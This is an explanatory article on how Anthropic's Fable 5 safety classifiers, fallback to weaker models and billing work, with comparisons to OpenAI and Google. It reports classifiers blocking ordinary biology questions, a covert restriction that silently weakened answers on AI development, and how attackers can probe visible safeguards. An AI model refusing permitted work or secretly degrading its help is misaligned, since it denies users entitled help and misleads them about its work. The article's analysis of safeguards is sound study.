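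Reading the whole conversation also helps catch tasks that become forbidden only gradually. When Anthropic ran the Chrome exploit benchmark with Fable's safeguards on, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Early in such a task, the model reads and runs code, which probably looks much like ordinary programming. The delay seems to have done little harm, since Anthropic reported that Fable made no progress on the cyber tasks in launch tests where a flag ended the attempt. None of the launch tests included attempts to evade the safeguards.

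### Why most flags are mistakes

Even a good classifier will mostly flag innocent people if harmful requests are rare. The following example uses invented numbers to show why.

Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 requests, and 1,000 of them are harmful. A single classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, or more than ten harmless requests for every harmful one.

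Now suppose the developer uses a probe with 99% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The probe passes 990 harmful requests and 49,950 harmless ones to a second classifier with 96% recall and the same false-positive rate. If their errors are independent, the second classifier catches about 950 of the 990 harmful requests and wrongly flags about 2,500 of the harmless ones.

| Detector (invented figures) | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
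|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Probe, then classifier | about 950 | about 2,500 | 28% |

Each stage alone wrongly flags more harmless requests than the single classifier does, but together they make only a quarter as many mistakes. The more compute-intensive classifier also has to examine only about 5% of the traffic. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe in Cunningham and colleagues' final system passed on a similar share, about 5.5% of requests.

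The example depends on the assumption that the two stages make independent errors. If both instead reacted to the word "virus" and made all their mistakes on the same harmless requests, the classifier would flag all 49,950 that the probe passed on. Real systems are probably somewhere between these extremes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a classifier agreed less than those of two classifiers, but they measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it is weak evidence about harmless requests. They also found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, so biology questions may benefit less from the second check than the example suggests.

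A rate of false flags that people hardly notice in a chat can interrupt a large share of long agent runs, because each extra request is another chance for an error. The two-stage detector in the example wrongly flags 0.25% of harmless requests, so the chance that it flags at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or about 5%. An AI agent may make 200 requests in a long job, which raises the chance to about 39%. With the single classifier's 1% rate, the two figures would be 18% and 87%.

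In practice, false positives are concentrated among people who work in the restricted fields, so the same average rate interrupts fewer sessions than it would if false positives were spread evenly, but it interrupts some sessions repeatedly. According to Constantin, users reported during the summer that harmless requests had triggered Fable's safeguards and that some sessions had stopped mid-task.

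Anthropic reported at launch that interventions occurred in under 5% of sessions. This figure counts both correct and mistaken flags, so it is not a false-positive rate, although it resembles the 5% in the example. It also depends on session length, which Anthropic did not report. A 5% rate for sessions of three requests would mean a far less accurate detector than a 5% rate for sessions of fifty.

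### The safety margin

Many of the mistakes come from the deliberate safety margin, which covers requests that are very likely harmless but hard to tell apart from dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that sophisticated attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. A classifier that blocked only obviously dangerous requests would miss such tasks.

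A developer can narrow the margin by raising the score at which the classifier flags a request. Suppose the developer in the example does this to the second classifier, and its false-positive rate falls from 5% to 2% while its recall falls from 96% to 90%. The system now wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless requests instead of 2,500, but it misses 109 harmful requests instead of about 50.

Whether this trade is good depends on what the extra harmful requests could lead to. Almost anyone would accept it for cheating in video games. In biology, a missed request might contribute to a catastrophe, while a mistaken flag usually means that a weaker model answers. This is a strong reason for a wider margin in biology than in most other subjects.

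However, one missed request may do less damage than it seems. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone without expertise would need reliable help with most of the steps in making a weapon. In a simple model of a 50-step process, they estimated that their classifiers would cut an attacker's chance of success by a factor of about 100,000, even though the attacker still got detailed answers to 60% of the questions and partial answers to the rest. The estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't recover from a mistake by asking again. It is also a poor guide to the risk from an expert who is stuck on a single step, and Anthropic's broader biology restrictions are mainly aimed at well-resourced groups with such experts.

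A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once, because it can separate requests that the old one confused. But building one takes time. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

A developer may also have to accept more mistakes when it learns of new threats. In June, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers for frontier AI development.

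### The biology complaints and the August rewrite

In June, an independent tester gave Fable 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, to measure how far the launch restrictions on biology reached. The test used 15 questions from each of eight subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that Fable blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Fable blocked no questions in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

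The test's overall false-positive rate of 36% mostly reflects the choice of subjects and would be far lower for ordinary traffic. It also includes the virology questions, which Anthropic meant to restrict. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to establish that the classifier flags school biology more often than virology. But the test shows that the classifier made little distinction between a school lesson and specialist material.

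By contrast, Fable blocked none of the 15 computer security questions. The cyber classifiers may have been more precise, or they may have flagged only practical work such as writing an exploit, which multiple-choice questions do not involve. The second explanation seems likely, because Anthropic trained the classifiers mainly on long practical tasks. If so, the test is weak evidence of how often programmers ran into false positives.

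Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, accepted some of the criticism, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Silicon Canals reported.

The complaints resumed when Fable returned on 1 July after its suspension. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* collected examples from users of the social network X. One had asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research, and another about mitochondria. Users saw a notice that the safeguards were intentionally broad and might flag safe, routine work. Some threatened to cancel their subscriptions.

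Anthropic spent several weeks on a fix, using the method that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025. It added detailed exceptions for harmless uses to the biology classifier's constitution and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then produced new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier. Finally, it checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful requests and dual-use research while letting more harmless requests through.

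The update reached Claude's apps and Anthropic's developer platform on 6 August, and the platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow. People could now get Fable's help understanding symptoms, interpreting laboratory results and learning biology, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work. Molecular design, virology and toxicology remained restricted.

If the update cut all biology fallbacks by 85%, as Anthropic stated in August, the first classifier was very imprecise. Dual-use requests still fell back after the update, so most of the blocks that disappeared should have been on requests that Anthropic had no need to restrict. At least five out of six earlier biology fallbacks would then have been unnecessary. This estimate doesn't hold if the 85% covers only elementary questions, as Anthropic later described it, or if the new classifier misses many more harmful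 requests. Anthropic could settle the second point by publishing both classifiers' recall on the same set of harmful requests, but the August announcement doesn't give these figures.

By September, Anthropic listed biology among the categories in which its classifiers had the lowest false-positive rates, a large change from June. This would have helped drug designers little, because a false positive is a flagged request that the policy is meant to allow, and the policy still restricted much of drug design. Anthropic also advised against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development. So when Fable blocked a drug designer's question, the classifier was usually working correctly. A more accurate classifier can't solve this problem, because a researcher and a weapon maker may ask the same question.

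## Passing a flagged request to a weaker model

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5.1 to write a working exploit for a flaw in the login page of her own small online shop. The classifier can't distinguish her from a thief, so it flags the request. Anthropic could block the request, but it usually passes it to an older model that is worse at building exploits.

### In the app

In Claude's apps, Anthropic automatically reruns the blocked request on an Opus model in the same conversation, shows a notice that the model has changed, and labels the answer with the new model's name. The programmer's request goes to Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards and may block the request too. If it does, she can reword the request or apply to the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic's scheme for vetting people who do security work.

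The app then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. If her next question is about delivery charges, Opus answers that too, even though no classifier would have flagged it. She can select Fable again from the menu, but Anthropic suggests editing the flagged message first so that it doesn't trigger another block.

She can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and she can either reword the request for Fable or send it unchanged to a weaker model. This setting suits someone who leaves Claude working on a long job and would rather come back to a paused job than one finished by a weaker model.

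### Through the API

Now suppose she uses a coding tool that another company has built on Claude. The tool reaches Fable through Anthropic's API, the interface that other companies' software uses to access the model. Fallback is off in the API until the developer sets it up. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a flagged request returns a normal, successful response, with "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. If the classifier blocked the request before the model produced any output, the response contains no answer. The response usually names the category that triggered the classifier, such as "cyber" or "bio", and includes a short explanation that the tool can show to the user.

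Because the response counts as a success, a company that watches only for errors won't notice that its product is giving people empty answers. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals separately and compare that count with the number of requests a fallback model answered.

A developer can add a setting to a request so that, if it is blocked, Anthropic's servers retry it on the model Anthropic recommends for its category. The developer can instead list up to three models to try in order. For Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as permitted choices. These choices depend on the model first requested, not on the category, so a developer could apparently name Opus 5 for cyber requests. Opus 5's own cyber classifiers would still check those requests, so the protection doesn't depend on every developer following Anthropic's recommendation.

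Some cloud platforms, including Amazon Bedrock, do not support this server-side retry. Developers there can use an Anthropic software library that resends the request, or write the retry themselves.

Only a classifier's block triggers the retry. If Fable is overloaded, the developer gets an error instead of an answer from Opus. If Opus is overloaded, or the developer has used up its Opus quota, the developer gets the original refusal and the name of a model to try directly. A company with a lot of flagged traffic therefore needs enough quota on the weaker model too.

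The setting applies to a single request, so it is easy to miss. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and omit the setting. In a program that runs several agents at once, each agent's requests need it. When a classifier blocks one agent's request, only that agent moves to the weaker model, and the others stay on Fable.

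### Blocks in mid-answer

If a classifier flags the request before Fable has written anything, the weaker model starts from the same request, and the user waits slightly longer for the first word.

Many products stream their answers, showing the words as the model produces them. If a block comes mid-answer in such a product, the user has already seen the beginning of Fable's answer. Anthropic keeps that text, marks where Fable stopped, and has the weaker model continue from there. If the product doesn't stream, the response leaves out Fable's unfinished answer, and the weaker model writes a new one without seeing it.

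During streaming, the weaker model gets the text of Fable's partial answer but not Fable's internal reasoning or any unfinished call to an outside tool. Only Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can read the reasoning that Fable 5.1 stores in a conversation, so Anthropic's older models can't read its reasoning from earlier turns either. When Opus takes over a long programming job, it can see what Fable wrote and the results of completed tool calls, but not the reasoning behind Fable's plan.

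This is a nuisance for an honest programmer, but it also limits how much an attacker gains from Fable's unfinished work. The visible text could still be useful to the attacker. If the classifiers act as late as they did in the Chrome exploit tests, Opus 4.8 takes over a conversation that already contains much of the stronger model's work. The launch tests in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* can't show whether Opus does better with that work than without it, because Opus did not take over after a flag in those tests.

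### The one-hour memory

After a fallback through the API, Anthropic's servers store which model answered for about an hour. Later requests in that conversation go straight to that model if they also have fallback turned on. Without this routing, Fable's classifiers would probably block each new turn too, because the flagged message is still in the conversation, and the customer would pay for some of those failed attempts.

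For this purpose, the servers store the name of the model that answered and a fingerprint computed from the earlier part of the conversation, not the messages themselves. The record applies only within the customer's organisation. Since it is tied to the conversation and not to the person, the programmer should be able to reach Fable again by starting a new conversation.

As in the app, harmless questions later in the conversation also go to the weaker model. But Anthropic warns developers that its servers may try Fable again at any time, so their software must be able to handle another refusal mid-conversation.

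### Choosing the weaker model by domain

When Fable 5 launched in June, Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests in every domain. By early August, flagged biology requests were going to the newer Opus 5, while cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8. The table below shows the arrangement for Fable 5 and 5.1 in October 2026. The last column applies to requests blocked before the model has written anything.

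| Category in the API | What the classifier suspects | Fallback model | Does the customer pay for the blocked request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help with malware, exploits or other attacks | Opus 4.8 | No |
| bio | Help with biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | Opus 5 | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | An Opus model | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | An attempt to make the model write out its internal reasoning | None recommended | Yes |
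| general_harms | Another breach of the usage policy | None listed | No |

A good fallback model is as capable as possible in general but too weak in the restricted domain to give an attacker much help. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 met this condition in biology because it could not help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 could. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8 but less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to dangerous discoveries. A biologist whose question to Fable 5 was blocked in August therefore got a better answer than in June.

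Opus 5 is too good at exploits to be a suitable fallback for cyber requests, and its own classifiers send flagged ones to Opus 4.8. If Fable passed the shop owner's exploit request to Opus 5, the request would probably still end up at Opus 4.8, after a second check and a longer wait.

Help Net Security reported in November that version 5.2 still sent flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says API customers still have to configure the fallback themselves.

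Anthropic's cheaper models also have fallbacks. Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, sends flagged requests about biology or building frontier AI to Opus 5, and flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5.5 can fall back only to Sonnet 5. Anthropic therefore has to keep older models running after releasing better ones, because the fallback models need to be weaker in the restricted domains.

Anthropic recommends no fallback in the API for requests to reproduce a model's reasoning. A weaker model couldn't supply Fable's reasoning, and its own reasoning might help someone train a rival. With Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic blocks these requests outright. But its October guide to the apps listed attempts to extract Fable's summarised thinking among the requests that may fall back, so either the apps worked differently from the API or one of the descriptions was out of date.

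Developers can trigger this block innocently, for example with a form that has a field for the model's reasoning. Resending the same prompt does not help. Anthropic recommends asking instead for a short explanation of the answer or the evidence behind it.

### Who pays for a blocked request

At the June launch, customers paid nothing for a request that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. By September, Anthropic was charging for such blocks in three categories: biology, frontier AI development and reasoning extraction. The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. An attacker looking for a gap in a classifier may have to try thousands of prompts, and without the charge, the blocked ones would be free.

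Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million *input tokens*, the tokens that the model reads. At that price, 10,000 blocked prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100. If each prompt included a 100,000-token document, the total would be $10,000. The charge is a trivial obstacle to a well-funded group that sends short prompts, but it makes attacks with long prompts more expensive. Blocked requests also count towards a customer's rate limits, which slows mass testing even when the requests are free.

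Anthropic chose the three charged categories because its classifiers made few false positives in them. Blocked cyber requests remain free, presumably because too many of them still come from honest programmers. That seems fair to customers, but it means the charge doesn't deter attackers in the domain where they can most easily make money. Anthropic says the list of charged categories may change, and it could add cyber if that classifier becomes accurate enough.

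In every category, if the block comes mid-answer, the customer pays for the input and the words Fable had already written. The customer also pays for any answer from the fallback model, at that model's price.

Switching models in a long conversation would also be expensive without a further adjustment. Anthropic can store a model's processing of the earlier conversation in a *cache*, so that the model doesn't have to repeat it at each turn. According to Bricken and colleagues, reading from the cache costs 10% of the normal input price, and writing to it costs 125%, or 200% if the cache is to last an hour. Each model needs its own cache, so switching models in a conversation of 100,000 tokens would cost the same as processing 125,000 ordinary input tokens, compared with 10,000 for continuing with the same model.

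Anthropic refunds this difference with a *fallback credit*, so the retry costs what it would have if the conversation had been on the weaker model from the start. Anthropic's own retry systems apply the credit automatically. Developers who write their own retry must claim the credit within five minutes and, in most cases, resend the conversation unchanged.

### Fallback compared with the alternatives

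Anthropic argues for fallback on the grounds that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable. Fallback and refusal differ at least as much in what they give an attacker.

| Response to a flagged request | Honest user | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Gets an answer, usually a less capable one | Gets only the help that the weaker model can and will give |
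| Hard block | Gets nothing until they reword the request or choose another model | Gets nothing, but can take the request to a weaker model himself |
| Refusal by the model | May get an explanation or a safer suggestion | Gets nothing unless he can talk the model round |
| Limited answer from the same model | Gets the strong model's help with the safe part | Gets the safe part, and everything else if a jailbreak works |

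A hard block protects little more than a fallback does if the public can already use the weaker model. If Fable blocks a request for an exploit, the user can open Opus 4.8 and ask again. The fallback only saves that step, for honest users as well as malicious ones. This argument doesn't hold when the weaker model's answer would itself be harmful, which is a good reason to block reasoning extraction outright.

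A model that declines a request itself can explain why and suggest something safer, but it is also the model that an attacker is trying to mislead with a jailbreak. A separate classifier gives the attacker a second system to defeat. Anthropic's API reports both kinds of refusal the same way, except that it names a category when a classifier was responsible.

A limited answer from Fable can be the most useful one for an honest person. For example, the shop owner could get Fable's best advice on repairing her login page, but not the exploit. However, Fable is still able to build the exploit, so the restriction works only as long as Fable keeps leaving it out. Once a request has fallen back to Opus 4.8, even a successful jailbreak of Opus can't produce work beyond Opus's ability. Fallback doesn't protect against an attacker who gets past Fable's classifiers.

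Anthropic originally planned to lower the quality of Fable's answers on frontier AI development without telling the user, Understanding AI reported. After a day of criticism, it switched to openly passing these requests to Opus 4.8.

Fallback also makes a wide safety margin easier for users to tolerate, as with Fable's biology restrictions in June. But a developer may leave a poor classifier in place for longer when its mistakes are less visible.

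### Rerouting at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI was switching models for safety reasons before Fable existed. In 2025 ChatGPT began moving messages on sensitive and emotional topics to a different model, and many subscribers objected, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. The purpose was to have a more careful model handle these messages, not to withhold a dangerous ability. dev.ua reported that the switch applied to one message at a time and that users could not turn it off.

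OpenAI's closest equivalent to Anthropic's fallback came with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity under its risk framework. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that look for suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in that domain.

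The first version of these checks applied to whole accounts. A programmer whose account triggered them could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex and had to join OpenAI's trusted access programme to get it back. This was harsher than Anthropic's fallback, which applies to a single conversation. OpenAI recognised that the programme would not suit everyone and planned to check individual requests in most cases.

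The rerouting began before most users could see it. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying user reported that the coding tool Codex suddenly became slower and felt different one afternoon. The user turned on detailed logs and found an entry from 12 February listing GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. This is good evidence of a switch without a visible notice, but the entry doesn't show what set off the monitors, so it doesn't establish that the switch was a mistake.

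OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and asked users to report errors. It first added a rerouting notice to a test version of its command-line tool and said the other versions would get it within days. By April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide for developers, described a notice that users saw when their requests were rerouted to GPT-5.2.

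In June, OpenAI tried another approach with GPT-5.6, letting users choose whether to switch models. When a cybersecurity or biology request needed a further check, the user could wait or avoid the delay by retrying with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI said this control would not switch models silently. If the user waited and the answer failed the check, OpenAI blocked it outright and displayed a message saying so.

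If a person sent many risky requests, OpenAI could still temporarily run the extra check on everything their account sent to the stronger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. In July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentioned the retry with Luna. It said only that the answer either continues after the check or may be withheld.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). These users keep the same model but get less help from it. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

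OpenAI still reroutes some requests. In November its troubleshooting advice for vetted cybersecurity users listed a notice that a request had gone to a fallback model to reduce the risk of cyber abuse. OpenAI did not name the fallback model or the products that show the notice, so it is hard to tell how common rerouting now is.

OpenAI handles its API differently from Codex. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error message and a temporary loss of access instead of an answer from a weaker model. If a business doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, the whole organisation can lose access because of one person's suspicious requests. With identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only that person, after warnings and a human review. Losing access deters repeated probing more strongly than Anthropic's small charges do, but a false positive can also do far more damage to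 an honest business.

Google restricts the most cyber-capable configuration of Gemini 3.8 Flash to a separate access tier, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. A developer can have such a tier whether or not it also passes flagged requests to a weaker model.

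## Telling users that a weaker model answered

Claude's apps show a notice whenever an Opus model answers a cybersecurity or biology request in Fable's place. But when Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, users who asked for help building frontier AI models were restricted without being told. Within two days, after an outcry among AI researchers, Anthropic agreed to make that restriction visible.

### The hidden restriction on AI development

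Anthropic's launch announcement listed classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised to tell users about every fallback. The announcement did not mention the restriction on AI development, which appeared only in the 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the next day, quotes the original passage in full.

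The restriction covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model, such as Claude). The card's examples were building pipelines for a model's first and largest stage of training, building systems that spread training over many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

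Fable would still answer these requests, but less well. The card listed three ways to weaken the answers. Anthropic could alter the prompt before it reached the model. It could add a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction. Or it could use *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which changes the model's behavior by training only a small number of weights. The card did not specify which Anthropic used.

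According to the original card, the first version of the restriction would not make Fable fall back to a different model. Several news reports, including Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, nevertheless described it as a secret switch to a weaker model. A log of which model answered would have correctly listed Fable, so checking it would not have revealed the restriction.

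### The objections and the reversal

Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, said it was appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the covert limits "secret sabotage" and thought they strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

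Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group fast.ai, argued that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic's lead would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the restriction would hold back people developing AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

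The research firm SemiAnalysis said the filters were already affecting its programming work on graphics chips, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*. This statement is weak evidence about the hidden restriction, because users could not tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one.

On Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card the next day. It kept the same three examples and wrote that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but removed the 0.03% estimate.

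Anthropic kept the restriction because its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, and it expected some developers to ignore the terms. It also gave a national-security reason, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for example by optimising their chips.

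### The case for hiding a restriction

A notice helps attackers as well as honest users. An attacker who sees one after every blocked prompt can keep changing the prompt until the notice stops appearing, and can automate the search. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge from the quality of each answer whether the restriction is still active, which is slower and less reliable.

Anthropic's public explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, added a second argument. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one needs less of a safety margin, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

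Later events give some support to this. Anthropic warned of more false positives as it refined the visible classifier. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reported being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter thought Opus 4.8's work was still good and would not have noticed the switch without being told.

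But the same essay points out that if hiding a restriction works so well, it is odd that Anthropic did not do so for cyberattacks. One possible reason is that an attacker can run an exploit and soon notice if it was deliberately broken, while an engineer who gets a mediocre training pipeline cannot easily tell how much better Fable could have made it. This does not fully explain the choice, because when Fable reports no flaws in a program, the user cannot tell whether it held back or the program is sound.

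Hiding the restriction might also have had the least effect on the developers Anthropic worried about most. They could learn from the system card what to look for, and a well-funded laboratory could compare many answers for signs of weakening. The secrecy would probably still have slowed such a laboratory down, because it would have had trouble knowing how capable Fable was without the restriction. A student with one puzzling answer would have been far less likely to work out what had happened.

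### What a hidden restriction costs honest users

A customer who pays for Fable and unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may act on it. If told that Opus answered, the customer can check the work more carefully, ask another company's model or give the job to a person. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert wrote that he could not trust the model for his own work building models. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict cyber and biology requests openly, and asked why it did not use the same kind of classifier for AI research. Anthropic started doing so soon afterwards.

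The hidden version also conflicted with Anthropic's published standards. Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, says Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is failing to. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the restriction pushed Claude to do the opposite. Training a model to be open about its limits gives users little assurance if the developer can override that training on selected requests.

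The hidden restriction would also have distorted research results. Suppose a university group tests whether Fable can speed up the training of small language models. It tries 20 tasks, and the restriction weakens five of the answers. The group then publishes a result that understates the model's ability, and another group repeating the experiment may get the same wrong result. If Opus answered those five tasks instead and the group was told, it could report them separately.

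People also can't report a mistake they cannot see. When Anthropic made the restriction visible, it told users they could report a mistaken flag through a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down in the apps or an appeal form for API requests. ClaudeDevs said in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* that these reports help the company tune its classifiers. Users could complain loudly about biology before the August rewrite because they had seen the notices. With a hidden classifier that was equally imprecise, or that Anthropic gradually widened, outsiders might have noticed only that Fable seemed worse.

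The restriction also casts doubt on many answers it doesn't affect. Even if Anthropic weakened only three answers in 10,000, anyone working near the boundary would have had reason to suspect that any poor answer was one of them. According to the LessWrong essay, its author spoke to many friends in AI safety research, and almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the restriction. They were extremely hesitant to use Fable at all.

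These drawbacks outweigh the benefit of secrecy here. A visible classifier may flag more people by mistake, but they still get an answer from Opus and know which model wrote it. If the classifier is hidden, no user can be sure which model answered, including those it never affects.

### The objections that remain

Making the restriction visible answered the complaints about deception, unreliable research and errors that users couldn't report, but it did not change who may use Fable to build AI. Willison welcomed the reversal but thought Anthropic should drop the whole category. Showing users a notice does not weaken Howard's complaint about Anthropic's lead.

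Howard proposed that the leading company stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing. That would be true only until another developer overtook the leader, and access to the leader's model would help them do so. But he is right that Anthropic's restriction slows other developers without slowing Anthropic.

The boundary is also still hard to draw, because safety researchers train models and study their internal workings, often with the same code and machines that a competitor would use. Anthropic's two vetted-access programmes cover cybersecurity and the life sciences, so neither gives an AI researcher an obvious way to get this restriction lifted. The researcher can at least see when a request is blocked and dispute it.

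On 11 June Lambert added a note crediting Anthropic for the quick change, but said it did not fully repair the broken trust. Trust is hard to restore partly because outsiders cannot confirm that no other hidden restriction exists. Forethought warns that a developer could use the same techniques on only a small group of users, making the model less honest with them on a sensitive question or biased towards a government. It suggests that companies pledge not to use undisclosed changes of this kind and publish a "system spec" that covers the whole product, including anything added after training. Such a pledge would be weak protection without outside checks, but it would give employees a clear standard for reporting a breach.

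A weakness that every user shares is less troubling. For example, Anthropic limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. Users see no notice when they reach such a limit, but researchers can measure it with an ordinary test.

### The model's apparent distress

Anthropic also examined whether the hidden restriction might harm the model, as part of its *model welfare* research, which it does in case AI systems have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The system card reports that early prototypes of the restriction caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress in running copies of Mythos 5. Anthropic then tracked the apparent distress using probes and outward signs in the text. Mythos 5 showed no more apparent distress with the launched version of the restriction than without it.

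Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the restriction and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the later fallback to the hidden version but still expressed some concerns, which Anthropic does not expect to resolve fully.

These findings do not establish that the model suffered. According to the same card, Mythos 5 was unusually sceptical of its own reports and repeatedly asked Anthropic to check them against evidence from its internal states. The reasoning failures are more concrete, and they suggest that it is hard to weaken a model in one subject without disrupting how it works. Fallback avoids this problem because Anthropic leaves both models unaltered.

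### Recording which model answered

A visible fallback protects research only if the researcher records it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, describes the trouble independent testers had in June. Claude Code, for instance, logged a switch to Opus 4.8 as a separate event, so testers who saved only the answers could mistake Opus's work for Fable's.

A model's score could depend heavily on how testers counted the flagged questions. Vals AI, a testing company, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Opus answering the flagged questions, the score was 93.18%, the second highest of any model. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place, so Opus had correctly answered about 38% of all the questions. The first score is a fair guide to what a customer would get with fallback turned on, but neither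 score measures Fable's own knowledge of science.

A tester can instead score only the tasks that Fable completed alone. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of these, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. This method comes closer to measuring Fable itself, but it leaves out about a third of the test, much of it science. The remaining tasks may suit some models better than others, so a fair comparison must use the same tasks for every model, as the evaluators did.

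Even a modest number of fallbacks can hide much of a model's advantage. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, Anthropic reported 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Fable fell back to Opus in 20.9% of attempts but lost about 70% of Mythos's lead over Opus. Perhaps Mythos's advantage was largest on the tasks that the classifiers flagged, or switching models partway through hurt performance. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since the test is small.

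To make such results interpretable, a researcher needs to keep at least the following records.

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The model requested and the model that answered, for every response | The researcher credits Fable with Opus's work |
| When the switch happened | A task that both models worked on looks like the work of one |
| Every refusal that no other model answered | A block looks like a wrong answer |
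| The surface and its fallback setting | Two groups get different results from the same prompts |
| The model version and the date of the test | A change to the classifiers looks like a change in the model |

Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, keeps many of these records automatically. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect stores the model requested, the model that answered and the number of requests that fell back for each response. It also marks the switch in the transcript and adds up the fallbacks for each test item. A researcher can then filter the results for every item where Opus produced some of the responses.

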